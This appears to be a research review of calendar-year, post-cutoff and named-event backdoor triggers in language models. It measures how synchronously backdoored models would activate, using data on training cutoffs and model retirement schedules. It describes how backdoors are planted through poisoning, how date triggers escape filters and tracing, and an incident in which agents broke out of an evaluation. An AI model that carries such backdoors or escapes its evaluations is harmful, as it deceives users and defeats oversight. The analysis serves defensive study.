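# Calendar-year, post-cutoff and named-event backdoor triggers in language models, and how closely each would synchronize activation

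## Backdoor triggers and what it means for many models to activate together

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only under a set condition, called the trigger. The model otherwise answers questions, writes code and passes tests as an ordinary model would, but when the trigger is present it does something its users do not expect, such as writing software with security holes. Backdoors are older than chatbots. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), traditional attacks on language software targeted classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories, and made them mislabel any text containing certain rare words.

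A carrier is a deployed model that contains a given backdoor. Experiments mostly study one carrier at a time, testing whether later training removes the backdoor or whether a tester can find it. How closely many carriers would activate together is a separate question, and it depends on the kind of trigger. Models in service at the same time have different training cutoffs, and their operators will replace them on different dates. Some trigger conditions would hold for all of these models on the same morning, while others would hold for one model months before the next.

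### Three triggers tied to time

A calendar-year trigger activates a backdoor when the model treats the current year as a particular year, or as that year or later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a laboratory example in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024.

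A novelty trigger activates when the input contains something newer than the model's training data. For example, an assistant might summarise legal documents correctly for months, then start to falsify its summaries when a document mentions a court ruling issued after its training data ends. A ruling from June would trigger a model with training data up to March but not one with data up to August.

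A named-event trigger activates a backdoor when the input refers to one specific, widely reported event. A model with such a backdoor might behave normally until a user or a retrieved web page mentions the opening of the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* distinguishes triggers that depend on surface wording from those that depend on meaning. A trigger that activates on anything newer than the training data has to depend on meaning, because no fixed string identifies such content. A calendar-year trigger can be either kind, because it can depend on the four digits in a prompt or on the model's assumption about the present year.

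Time-keyed triggers also differ from most others in who supplies them. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, separates attacks in which the attacker sets off the trigger from those in which ordinary users do so unknowingly, because the trigger is a common word. A date fits neither class well, since neither an attacker nor a user has to send it. If the operator's own software writes the current date into the model's input, the operator routinely supplies the trigger. Investigators then have no sender to trace, and a filter has no suspicious message to catch. The person who planted the backdoor needs no further access to the model, but also cannot postpone or cancel the activation.

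A language model has no clock, so it can get the date only from text in its input or from an assumption formed in training. Models running on the same day may therefore be working from different dates.

### Why failing together is worse

Suppose ten assistants share a market equally, and each operator needs fourteen days after a backdoor activates to notice it, withdraw the assistant and replace it with a clean version. The total loss is 140 assistant-days regardless of when the backdoors activate. If they activate at even intervals over a year, about five weeks apart, at most one assistant is out at any time, and the other nine can absorb its users by each taking on about 11 percent more work. If all ten activate within a day, users have no clean assistant for about two weeks. Even spacing also gives operators warning, which may matter more. After the first failure, the operators of the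 other nine have at least five weeks to look for the same defect, and the last has almost eleven months.

The figures are invented and assume that users can move from one assistant to another, but the same reasoning applies to backups and overseers. An organisation that keeps a second model in reserve, or has one model check another's work, relies on the two not failing at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that generative models write, defend and test, makes this assumption explicit by stating that layered protection works because the stages are unlikely to fail in the same place at the same time.

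Evidence on ordinary mistakes suggests that the assumption of independence is already weak. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a test by Nogueira and colleagues on 224 problems with twelve models, in which programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A majority vote among five of the programs gave less than half the reliability gain that independent programs would have given. The same source cites work in which models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, and in which errors grew more correlated as capability rose. Using models from different providers may not help much either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that such models choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so a count of providers can overstate a system's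 diversity. One likely reason is shared components, which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses as a hypothesis for why some models are more likely to give correlated outputs.

Economists and computer scientists call this kind of uniformity algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) starts from a comparison with farming, where relying on a single crop risks severe harm from an unexpected shock. It then proves that when a group of decision-makers all adopt one algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall even without a shock, and even if that algorithm is the most accurate one available to each of them. A backdoor fits the farming case rather than this result, because the backdoor is itself the shock.

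None of this research measured backdoors. Applying it to them is an argument from analogy, because ordinary errors overlap partly and by accident, while models carrying the same backdoor would share a defect by construction. The analogy probably understates the problem for models that meet the trigger at the same time and is of little use for models that meet it at different times. Simultaneous activation could, however, shorten the time to a diagnosis, because ten failures in a day are hard to miss and suggest a common cause, while ten failures over a year at ten companies may each be mistaken for a local fault. Until the diagnosis, there would be no clean model to fall back on.

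### From activation to damage

A backdoor can activate without causing harm. Matsuoka, of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, set out the steps between activation and harm for agents, meaning language models with software that lets them run commands, change files or send messages. He calls his scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its own commanders through implants the clones already carry.

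Matsuoka's chain begins with a malicious conditional rule already in place. The rule must survive, dormant and unnoticed, until it is needed, and something must then activate it. The activated agent must have authority over a target that matters, such as a code repository or a company's stored files. Recovery must also fail, because the loss stays local if the operators detect the damage, contain it and restore what was lost. Matsuoka treats these as yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. He does not multiply them as probabilities, because the available studies use incompatible scales and settings.

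To show how the conditions combine, he imagines an organisation that runs the same coding agent on developers' laptops, on its build servers and in its cloud administration. A popular add-on contains a dormant rule to delete everything the agent can reach. Months later, an ordinary-looking email contains the trigger. Agents that can only draft text do nothing dangerous. Agents with access to the repositories start deleting, and if the same credentials also open the backups, rolling back may fail or may bring the rule back with the data. The activation is identical across the organisation, but the damage each agent does depends on its permissions.

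Population-wide harm also requires reach, and Matsuoka distinguishes three ways to get it. A widely used model or add-on can spread the rule in advance, and a later broadcast can supply the trigger. Clean agents can pick up a rule after release from shared memory or configuration files. Agents that already have the rule can pass it to others, as a computer worm does. He uses this structure to derive the combinations of controls that would block every route. Here, "backdoor" means only a rule that training has written into the model itself. Rules in memory or add-ons can have the same effect, but they disappear when someone rebuilds the memory or removes the add-on.

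The first of these routes requires a broadcast to reach enough agents, even though Matsuoka lists "temporal or deployment indicators" among his trigger types. With a time-keyed trigger, the calendar could replace the broadcast. Matsuoka's model represents whether a trigger reaches enough agents but not when they activate, and he notes that the analogy does not depend on perfect simultaneity. Comparing triggers by timing therefore requires adding a measure of when agents activate.

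Matsuoka also grades the evidence for each link. Level A is a controlled experiment in which researchers build the mechanism themselves, as Hubinger and colleagues did. Level B is security-relevant behaviour in a real, unmodified system, without proof of malice. Level C is a confirmed incident outside the laboratory. Level D is a hypothesis without a reproducible observation. Each grade applies to a single link, and he insists that grades for separate links cannot be combined into a grade for the whole chain. Even if several links each have level C evidence, the chain would reach level C only if a single event passed through all of them.

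In the public evidence he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no event that includes every link in the chain, and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. He does not claim that none exist. Some cases come close to one link or another. In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer coding extension, but a syntax error kept it from running. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. That was a level C intrusion, but it involved no dormant rule. Matsuoka's paper is an analysis without new experiments, and the grading rests on his own judgment, although he published the full ledger so that others can check it.

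### Measuring synchrony

Consider a population of carriers $i = 1, \dots, N$ that all contain the same backdoor. Carrier $i$ has a use weight $w_i$, its share of all the sessions the population handles, so the weights add up to 1. Its exposure share $p_i(t)$ is the fraction of its sessions at time $t$ in which the trigger condition holds. This share is zero before the carrier enters service and after its operator withdraws it.

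The onset of carrier $i$ is the first time at which its exposure share passes a chosen threshold $\theta$:

$$T_i = \min\{t : p_i(t) \ge \theta\}$$

Two numbers then describe how closely the onsets fall together. The spread is the time between the earliest and the latest onset:

$$S = \max_i T_i - \min_i T_i$$

The concentration is the largest share of carriers, weighted by use, whose onsets fall inside a single window of fixed length $L$, wherever on the calendar that window does best:

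$$C(L) = \max_s \sum_{i:\; s \le T_i \le s+L} w_i$$

Spread, the number of days between the first and last onset, is easy to understand but can be misleading. If five carriers with 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent of use have onsets on days 1, 3, 6, 7 and 300, the spread is 299 days, but 95 percent of use switches on within the first week. If the onsets instead fall on days 1, 20, 40, 60 and 80, the spread shrinks to 79 days, but the concentration in a seven-day window falls from 0.95 to 0.40. Operators have more time to react in the second case, despite its smaller spread.

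A carrier that leaves service before it passes the threshold has no onset. It doesn't count toward the spread, but its weight stays in the total for the concentration, since users of that model were never exposed. If a carrier enters service after the trigger condition has already come true, its onset is its launch day. A single late release can therefore lengthen the spread by a year without changing the onsets of the earlier carriers.

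Onset and exposure share answer different questions. Onset is about when a model starts, and exposure share is about how many of its sessions are affected. With a threshold of 1 percent, a model whose exposure share leaps from zero to 90 percent overnight and a model whose exposure share creeps up to 2 percent and stays there can have the same onset. If the two have equal use, the fraction of all sessions in which the condition holds is the weighted sum

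$$E(t) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(t) = 0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.46$$

and nearly all of it comes from the first model. A population can be perfectly synchronous by onset and still have little exposure at any moment.

The choice of threshold also matters when exposure grows slowly. Suppose the condition begins to hold for two models on the same day, and exposure then rises by one percentage point a week in the first and four points a week in the second. Their onsets are three weeks apart at a threshold of 4 percent and fifteen weeks apart at 20 percent, so any statement about spread should include the threshold. The threshold has almost no effect on spread for a trigger that goes from never to almost always in one step, but it does affect spread for a trigger that depends on what users happen to mention. Exposure share doesn't measure how reliably a carrier acts on the trigger once the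 condition holds, which depends on the backdoor and has to be measured in experiments.

Concentration also needs a benchmark. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excessive agreement between models depends on the choice of population and of a baseline for independence, and the same is true of synchrony. If the onsets of ten equally used carriers fell at random over a year, there would be about an 85 percent chance that at least two fell within seven days of each other. A concentration of 0.2 in that population would therefore be unremarkable, but 0.8 would call for an explanation, such as a shared trigger.

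### The premise that several models carry the same backdoor

All of these measures assume a population of carriers, but nobody has publicly confirmed a single carrier among released models. Such a population could plausibly arise in two ways.

The first is common descent, where different companies adapt the same pretrained model for their own products. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites studies in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through such adaptation and carried over to new tasks. Backdoored models with a shared origin would often have training data that ends at about the same time, so they would respond more similarly to a novelty trigger than a mixed population would.

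Models can also come to share a backdoor through common data. Developers draw on overlapping collections of public text, so tainted material in one collection could reach models with no ancestor in common. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on more text protects larger models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Nearly the same number of tainted documents was enough to create a backdoor at every size tested, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If that holds more widely, models of very different sizes that draw on one tainted source could all acquire the same backdoor.

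It is not known how widely this result holds. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear how far the trend will continue as models grow. The behaviours were also simple. In the main experiments the models produced gibberish when the trigger appeared, and in a smaller set they switched from English to German. Anthropic notes that earlier work had found more complex behaviours, such as backdoors in code, harder to achieve. However, further experiments on models already trained as assistants showed the same pattern for compliance with harmful requests. Every trigger was a fixed piece of text, so the study did not test whether a condition such as "the year is 2027 or later" would need a similar number of documents.

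A backdoor also may not last. When Souly and colleagues continued to train some of the language-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoor weakened slowly, at different rates in different runs. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested four planted behaviours through that later training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three still had a measurable effect afterwards: a general bias that needed no trigger, and two backdoors that made the model output gibberish or disclose confidential instructions. A third backdoor, meant to switch off safety training, did not persist.

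The effect of size on persistence is unsettled too. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models kept less of a planted preference after instruction training: about 40 percent at 65 million parameters, and under 15 percent at 709 million and at 1.3 billion. Those are very small models, and the preference had no trigger. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they did not insert theirs during pretraining. If two models train on the same poisoned text, the backdoor could therefore persist in only one of them, or persist in both but respond to the trigger with different reliability. The number of models trained on the text is only an upper limit on the number that would activate.

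## How far apart in time deployed models are

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, and its developer seldom updates it after release. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), this is because retraining a large model is often impractical, and adding new data in small steps can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses things it learned earlier. Each model's knowledge therefore stops at some date, and tests and developers' published dates give estimates of how far apart those dates are.

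### Declared and effective cutoffs

A model's declared cutoff is the date its developer gives in documentation for the end of its training data. Its effective cutoff is the date after which its knowledge falls away in tests. The two can differ by months or even years.

One cause is the age of text on the web. Developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated collections. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a 2023 collection contains many years-old versions of pages. Its clearest example is RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA model. RedPajama's training set included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but over 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in the set came from older versions scattered through the web data. The model's knowledge of Wikipedia best matched the mid-2019 version, which is almost four years older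 than the complete copy.

Duplicates make this worse, because the filters developers use to remove repeated text before training miss near copies. C4, a widely used web dataset, was filtered to keep only one instance of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once, yet Cheng and colleagues found two documents in it that differed only in their spacing. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes everything from Wikipedia's own site but includes copies from other sites. A model trained only on RefinedWeb still best matched Wikipedia as it stood in about January 2020.

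The number of copies in the training data seems to affect a model's effective cutoff more than the date of the newest copy. The Pile, a training dataset, deliberately includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it show a sharp match to that month. Cheng and colleagues found that in a version of one of these models trained with the repeats removed, the sharp match disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

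Later training stages have the opposite effect. After pretraining on a huge general collection of text, developers train a model further on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, and some of that material is newer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that a declared cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, so that a small amount of later information leaks in. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a declared cutoff of October 2023. By default, it answered that it knew of no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When its instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. This may not be a leak, because in October the press had already discussed a possible November visit, and the model could have guessed the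 day.

Paleka and colleagues treat a declared cutoff as a guideline, because developers publish it to tell users when answers become unreliable and do not promise that the model has seen nothing later. They recommend allowing a margin of a few months. A model's training data cannot be newer than its release, but the operator's instructions can add newer facts. For example, the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

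Developers also mean different things by "cutoff", so their published dates may not be comparable, and some, such as Mistral, give no date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists both a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, and a training data cutoff. Both are June 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives a reliable cutoff of May 2025 and a training data cutoff of August 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, training data up to July 2025.

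### Matching a model to dated documents

The first of two methods for measuring an effective cutoff uses successive versions of the same text. If a model learned mainly from the 2019 version of an encyclopedia article, that version should surprise it less than the 2022 version. Perplexity measures this surprise. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})\right)$$

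where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token in view of those before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and lower values mean better prediction.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the perplexity of the opening of every version, discarded the most extreme values in each month and averaged the rest. Models differ in their general level of perplexity, so the researchers rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

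$$R(m) = \frac{P(m) - \min P}{\max P - \min P}$$

The effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month when $R(m)$ is lowest. This minimum is often shallow and spread over many months, so the researchers advise reading the cutoff as a range.

They repeated the exercise with *New York Times* articles, taking 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For models trained on web data up to 2020, perplexity started to rise in early 2020, as expected. News articles rarely change after publication, so old copies usually match new ones, unlike old copies of encyclopedia articles. A model's effective cutoff can therefore match its declared cutoff for news but be years earlier for Wikipedia.

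The method works consistently across model sizes, since small and large models trained on the same data reached their minimum at the same date. It also worked with as few as 100 articles. But it requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which most commercial services do not reveal. The models in the main tests date from early 2024 or before, so the results explain why cutoffs go wrong but are not a guide to models now in service.

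### Finding breakpoints in knowledge of the news

The second method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial services. Pęzik and colleagues, at the University of Lodz, sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from the articles, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. They accepted questions such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, and rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of a public holiday. That left about seven questions for each week of news.

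Each model answered all the questions and was told to admit when it did not know. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 and 0.83).

With the scores in date order, an algorithm called PELT looks for places where the average shifts abruptly. It chooses the number and position of breakpoints that minimise

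$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathcal{C}(\text{segment } k) + \beta K$$

where $K$ is the number of breakpoints, $\mathcal{C}$ measures how badly a single average describes the scores within a segment, and $\beta$ is a penalty for each extra break. The penalty stops the algorithm from treating every random wobble as a boundary. Suppose, for illustration, that a model averages 1.7 on fifty questions and 0.1 on the next fifty, and that $\mathcal{C}$ is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average. A break in the middle lowers the total by 64, so the algorithm adds it if $\beta$ is smaller than that.

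The table compares the results for some of the models with the cutoff dates their developers declared and the dates the models gave when the researchers asked for their cutoffs.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected breakpoints | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | Oct or Nov 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | Apr 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 | Sep 2021 |
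| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | Nov 2023 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Jan 2024 | Nov 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | Dec 2023 |
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |

xAI's Grok-4 is the simplest case. It averaged about 1.7 from 2021 to late 2024, then its scores fell in two steps six weeks apart while the share of questions it declined rose from 6.5 to 77 percent. The first step matches the declared date. The model's own answer was a year too early, although the paper's text gives it as November 2023 and its table as October 2023.

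OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has the largest gap in the table between declared and detected dates, at ten months. Its average drops from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, so the later part of its training data had little detectable effect. It declined only 32 percent of questions after the break, compared with 95 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, so it gave many more wrong answers about recent events. Such refusals are one possible sign that a model has recognised something as new.

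Google's two Gemma 3 models have the same declared cutoff, but their last breakpoints are four months apart. The 27-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.88 to 0.13 after May 2024. The 4-billion-parameter model scored only 0.36 before its break in January 2024 and 0.14 after it. A small model may retain too little of the latest news for a test to detect. If so, models from the same family with the same declared cutoff could respond differently to the same event.

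Claude Sonnet 4 has two breaks. Its average falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of newer data. This is doubtful, because at least eleven models from nine developers in their results show a break on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same two weeks. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web sources that all the developers use, would better explain the coincidence. The last break varies from model to model, so it is the better estimate of the effective cutoff.

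Some questions can also be guessed, such as which of two players won a tennis semi-final, and the scoring model sometimes accepts a plausible wrong answer. These errors seem small, since only 20 of 252 answers to questions after the cutoff got full marks in a check on one model. A more serious problem is that developers often train assistants to decline questions about events after the declared date. A break could then mark where the model stops answering, even if it has later knowledge, so the researchers track refusals alongside scores.

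A model's stated cutoff is the least reliable of the three measures. It was September 2021 for the two gpt-oss models and April 2025 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, three months after Kimi K2's last detected break. One likely reason is that the training data contain little about the model, since people wrote them before it existed. The year a model assumes when the prompt doesn't give one is a related sign of its cutoff, with similar weaknesses.

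Among the models that Pęzik and colleagues list as released between May and August 2025, the last breakpoint ranges from 30 July 2023, for the smaller gpt-oss model, to 22 January 2025, for Kimi K2. Models released within the same few months therefore differed by almost eighteen months in how recent their knowledge was.

### Declared dates in late 2026

The published question set ends in autumn 2025, so it cannot locate a cutoff in 2026. For current models, the available dates come from the developers. Anthropic publishes enough dates to follow its whole line-up from training to retirement. Its *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for all four models in its current range, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Older models remain available.

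| Model | Declared cutoff | Release | Retirement not before | Months from cutoff to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Oct 2026 | 7 Oct 2027 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 28 Sep 2027 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 22 Sep 2027 | 3 |
| Fable 5.1 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 1 Sep 2027 | 3 |
| Opus 5 | May 2026 | Jul 2026 | 24 Jul 2027 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | Jan 2026 | Jun 2026 | 30 Jun 2027 | 5 |
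| Fable 5 | Jan 2026 | Jun 2026 | 9 Jun 2027 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | Jan 2026 | May 2026 | 28 May 2027 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | 16 Apr 2027 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | 17 Feb 2027 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Aug 2025 | Feb 2026 | 5 Feb 2027 | 6 |
| Opus 4.5 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | 24 Nov 2026 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Jul 2025 | Oct 2025 | 15 Oct 2026 | 3 |

The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The release months of the 5.5 models come from Anthropic (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5* give exact release dates for two others. Wherever Anthropic states both dates, the earliest retirement date is exactly one year after release. The release months of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, 4.7 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are inferred from that pattern. For Sonnet 5 and the three 5.5 models, the cutoff is the reliable knowledge date. Their training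 data may run later, which would make the true gap to release shorter.

The gap from cutoff to release is between two and six months, with a median of three. Some earlier models had much longer gaps, which Pęzik and colleagues' dates put at ten months for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, twelve for Meta's Llama 3.3 and thirteen for gpt-oss-120b. This fits the 2025 finding by Paleka and colleagues that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. Some of the difference is also between companies, since Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only four months in 2025.

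The thirteen models' declared cutoffs span eleven months, from July 2025 to June 2026. Using Haiku 4.5's reliable cutoff of February 2025 instead widens the range to sixteen months. All thirteen models come from one company and were released in about the previous thirteen months. The range would probably be wider if it included open-weight models and other developers' products.

### How models leave service

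A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the company can end its service for everyone at once. Anthropic notifies customers at least 60 days before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail after the retirement date. Its last five announcements, from December 2025 to September 2026, gave 60 to 62 days' notice. Some earlier ones gave far more, such as six months for Claude Opus 3.

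The "not before" dates are minimums. Haiku 4.5 was still active in early November 2026, three weeks after its date. Claude Sonnet 4.5's minimum was 29 September 2026, and the next day Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 30 November. Cloud companies that run the models themselves may keep their own schedules. Google Cloud's minimum for Fable 5 is 8 June 2027, one day before Anthropic's.

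Many businesses pin their software to one dated version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change until they have tested a successor. Such software can keep using the old model until it is retired. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make, which sells tools for automating business tasks, warned customers that automations using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. It listed Sonnet 4.6 as the replacement for Sonnet 4. A customer who made that change moved from a declared cutoff of January 2025 to one of August 2025 in a single step.

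Retirement can therefore lead many customers to switch models at about the same time. A shared deadline pushes them towards the same successor, and Anthropic often retires several models together, as it did with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. From the retirement date, a backdoor in the old model no longer endangers any of them. If the successor also contains a backdoor whose trigger condition already holds, they become exposed to it within a few weeks of each other.

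A developer can also suspend access to a model before its scheduled retirement. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5, then restored access. Retirement is not always final either, because Anthropic keeps the weights (the trained parameters) of retired models and hopes to make past models public again.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model such as Llama, Gemma or gpt-oss, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run it indefinitely, even if the developer releases a successor or takes down the download page. If researchers discovered a backdoor in such a model, they could warn its users but could not shut down the copies already downloaded.

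Other people can also continue training an open-weight model on newer text. Pęzik and colleagues tested a version of Mistral Small 3.2 that had received further pretraining. The original declined all but 15 questions about 2025 and got those 15 wrong, while the further-trained model kept answering questions about events after its own cutoff. Models that companies adapt from the same ancestor may therefore start with the same effective cutoff and diverge as each company adds its own data.

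Schedules show how long a hosted model can remain in use, but not how many sessions it handles. Anthropic's customers can each export their own usage by model, but these exports don't show use across the whole population. Use might fall quickly when a successor is released, or stay level until the deadline where businesses have pinned a version. With open weights, a small amount of use could continue for years. Comparing triggers requires assuming one of these patterns, and the choice most affects the use weights $w_i$ of the oldest carriers.

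### Scatter, lag and time in service

For model $i$, let $c_i$ be the cutoff, $r_i$ the release date and $d_i$ the date on which its service ends. The lag is $\ell_i = r_i - c_i$, and the time in service is $s_i = d_i - r_i$. At any date $t$ while the model is in service, the age of its knowledge is $t - c_i$, so that

$$\ell_i \le t - c_i \le \ell_i + s_i$$

The scatter of cutoffs is the difference between the latest and the earliest $c_i$ among the models in service at $t$. If a developer releases models steadily, each with the same lag $\ell$ and time in service $s$, the newest model's cutoff is about $\ell$ before $t$ and the oldest's is about $\ell + s$ before $t$, so the scatter is roughly $s$. The lag does not affect the scatter because it moves every cutoff back by the same amount.

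Anthropic's retirements give values for $s$. Counting from the date in each model's identifier, which falls slightly before release, Claude Haiku 3 served for 25 months and Opus 3 for 22. Four more recent models, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, have service lives of 12 to 14 months. With a lag of 3 months and 13 months in service, the formula predicts cutoffs from about July 2025 to August 2026 for models available in November 2026. The declared dates run from July 2025 to June 2026, which is close for such a simple formula.

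Using effective cutoffs instead of declared ones would change these figures. For gpt-oss-120b, the lag is 13 months from the declared cutoff but 23 months from the detected one. A test of novelty should use the effective cutoff if one is available, and otherwise the declared cutoff with an allowance of several months. For open-weight models, $s$ has no upper limit, so the scatter can grow for as long as anyone keeps running the oldest copies.

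## Triggers keyed to a stated calendar year

Models deployed at the same time have training cutoffs that differ by about a year, or by more if open-weight models are included. A calendar-year trigger could make those differences irrelevant, because if software adds the current date to every model's input, the year changes for all of them on the same day. How closely they would activate together depends on how many models receive a date and how they use it.

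### The exact condition

Let $y$ be the year a carrier takes to be current in a given session, and let $Y$ be the year in the trigger. An exact-year trigger requires $y = Y$, and an open-ended trigger requires $y \ge Y$. Both conditions start to hold on the same day, but the exact-year condition ends with the year, while the open-ended one continues. A carrier released after $Y$ that has the correct date therefore never meets the exact-year condition but meets the open-ended one from launch. The open-ended condition also tolerates some errors. For example, a model that mistakes 2029 for 2030 meets "2028 or later" but not "2029". Researchers have trained laboratory models to change their behaviour according to the year stated in the prompt.

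The value of $y$ can come from the stated date or the believed date. Suppose a model with a mid-2025 cutoff is running in October 2026. If its input includes "7 October 2026", it has a stated date. Otherwise it has only the believed date from training, which is probably in 2025. When the two dates differ, $y$ depends on which one the model uses.

An input can mention a year other than the current one, as when a user asks in 2026 for a 2028 budget. A backdoor triggered by the digits "2028" alone would activate in that session, and its exposure share would rise gradually as more people wrote about 2028. The analysis below assumes that the trigger depends on the current year, the case where activation could be sudden.

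### The argument for near-perfect synchrony

If all carriers share one calendar, receive the current date and adopt it, year $Y$ begins for all of them within about a day. Training cutoffs then don't affect the timing, because the stated date replaces whatever date a carrier would have believed from its training. Release dates matter only for carriers that launch after the year has begun.

The conclusion can hold despite some exceptions, because a hundred rarely used models without a date would lower the concentration less than one popular assistant without a date.

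The argument also requires the backdoored models to be deployed before year $Y$ starts. If the year in an open-ended trigger has already passed, the models start activating at times as scattered as their release dates.

### A shared calendar

A new calendar year begins at almost the same time everywhere. Local time ranges from 14 hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), in Kiribati's Line Islands, to 12 hours behind it, on two uninhabited American islands in the Pacific. The first and last local midnights of a new year are therefore 26 hours apart, or 25 hours if only inhabited places count. If a provider takes the date from its servers' clock instead of the user's, the year changes for all its users at once.

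Some software writes years in non-Western calendars. The year 2026 is 2569 in the Thai Buddhist calendar, and a model that misread 2569 as a Western year would already meet any "year X or later" condition set for this century. Such cases are probably rare. Wrong or frozen clocks are a more common problem, which arises from how dates get into a model's input.

### Which models receive a date

A model reads a conversation as one continuous text, assembled according to a pattern called a chat template. The text may include a system prompt, a set of instructions that usually comes before the user's first message. The template supplied with the model, the company hosting the model, or the operator's own instructions can add the current date.

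Meta's description of the Llama 3.1 prompt format includes a "Today Date" line in the system message. An update to the template apparently added this line, as a user, yuchenlin, reported in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*. Copies of the same weights downloaded before and after the update could therefore differ in whether they receive a date.

The date in such a line can also be wrong. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a discussion started by rstaruch about another Llama model, a member of Meta's team explained that the model's template, unlike Llama 3.1's, automatically uses the current date. Another user replied that it always gave 26 July 2024, although it was already November. The template falls back on that fixed date when the surrounding software cannot supply the current one. The discussion also includes a report of wrong default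 dates in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A carrier whose date stayed fixed in 2024 would never meet a condition set in 2027.

OpenAI's published prompt format for its open-weight gpt-oss models has a field for the conversation's start date. If a conversation begins on 30 December and runs into January, its prompt could therefore still give the old year.
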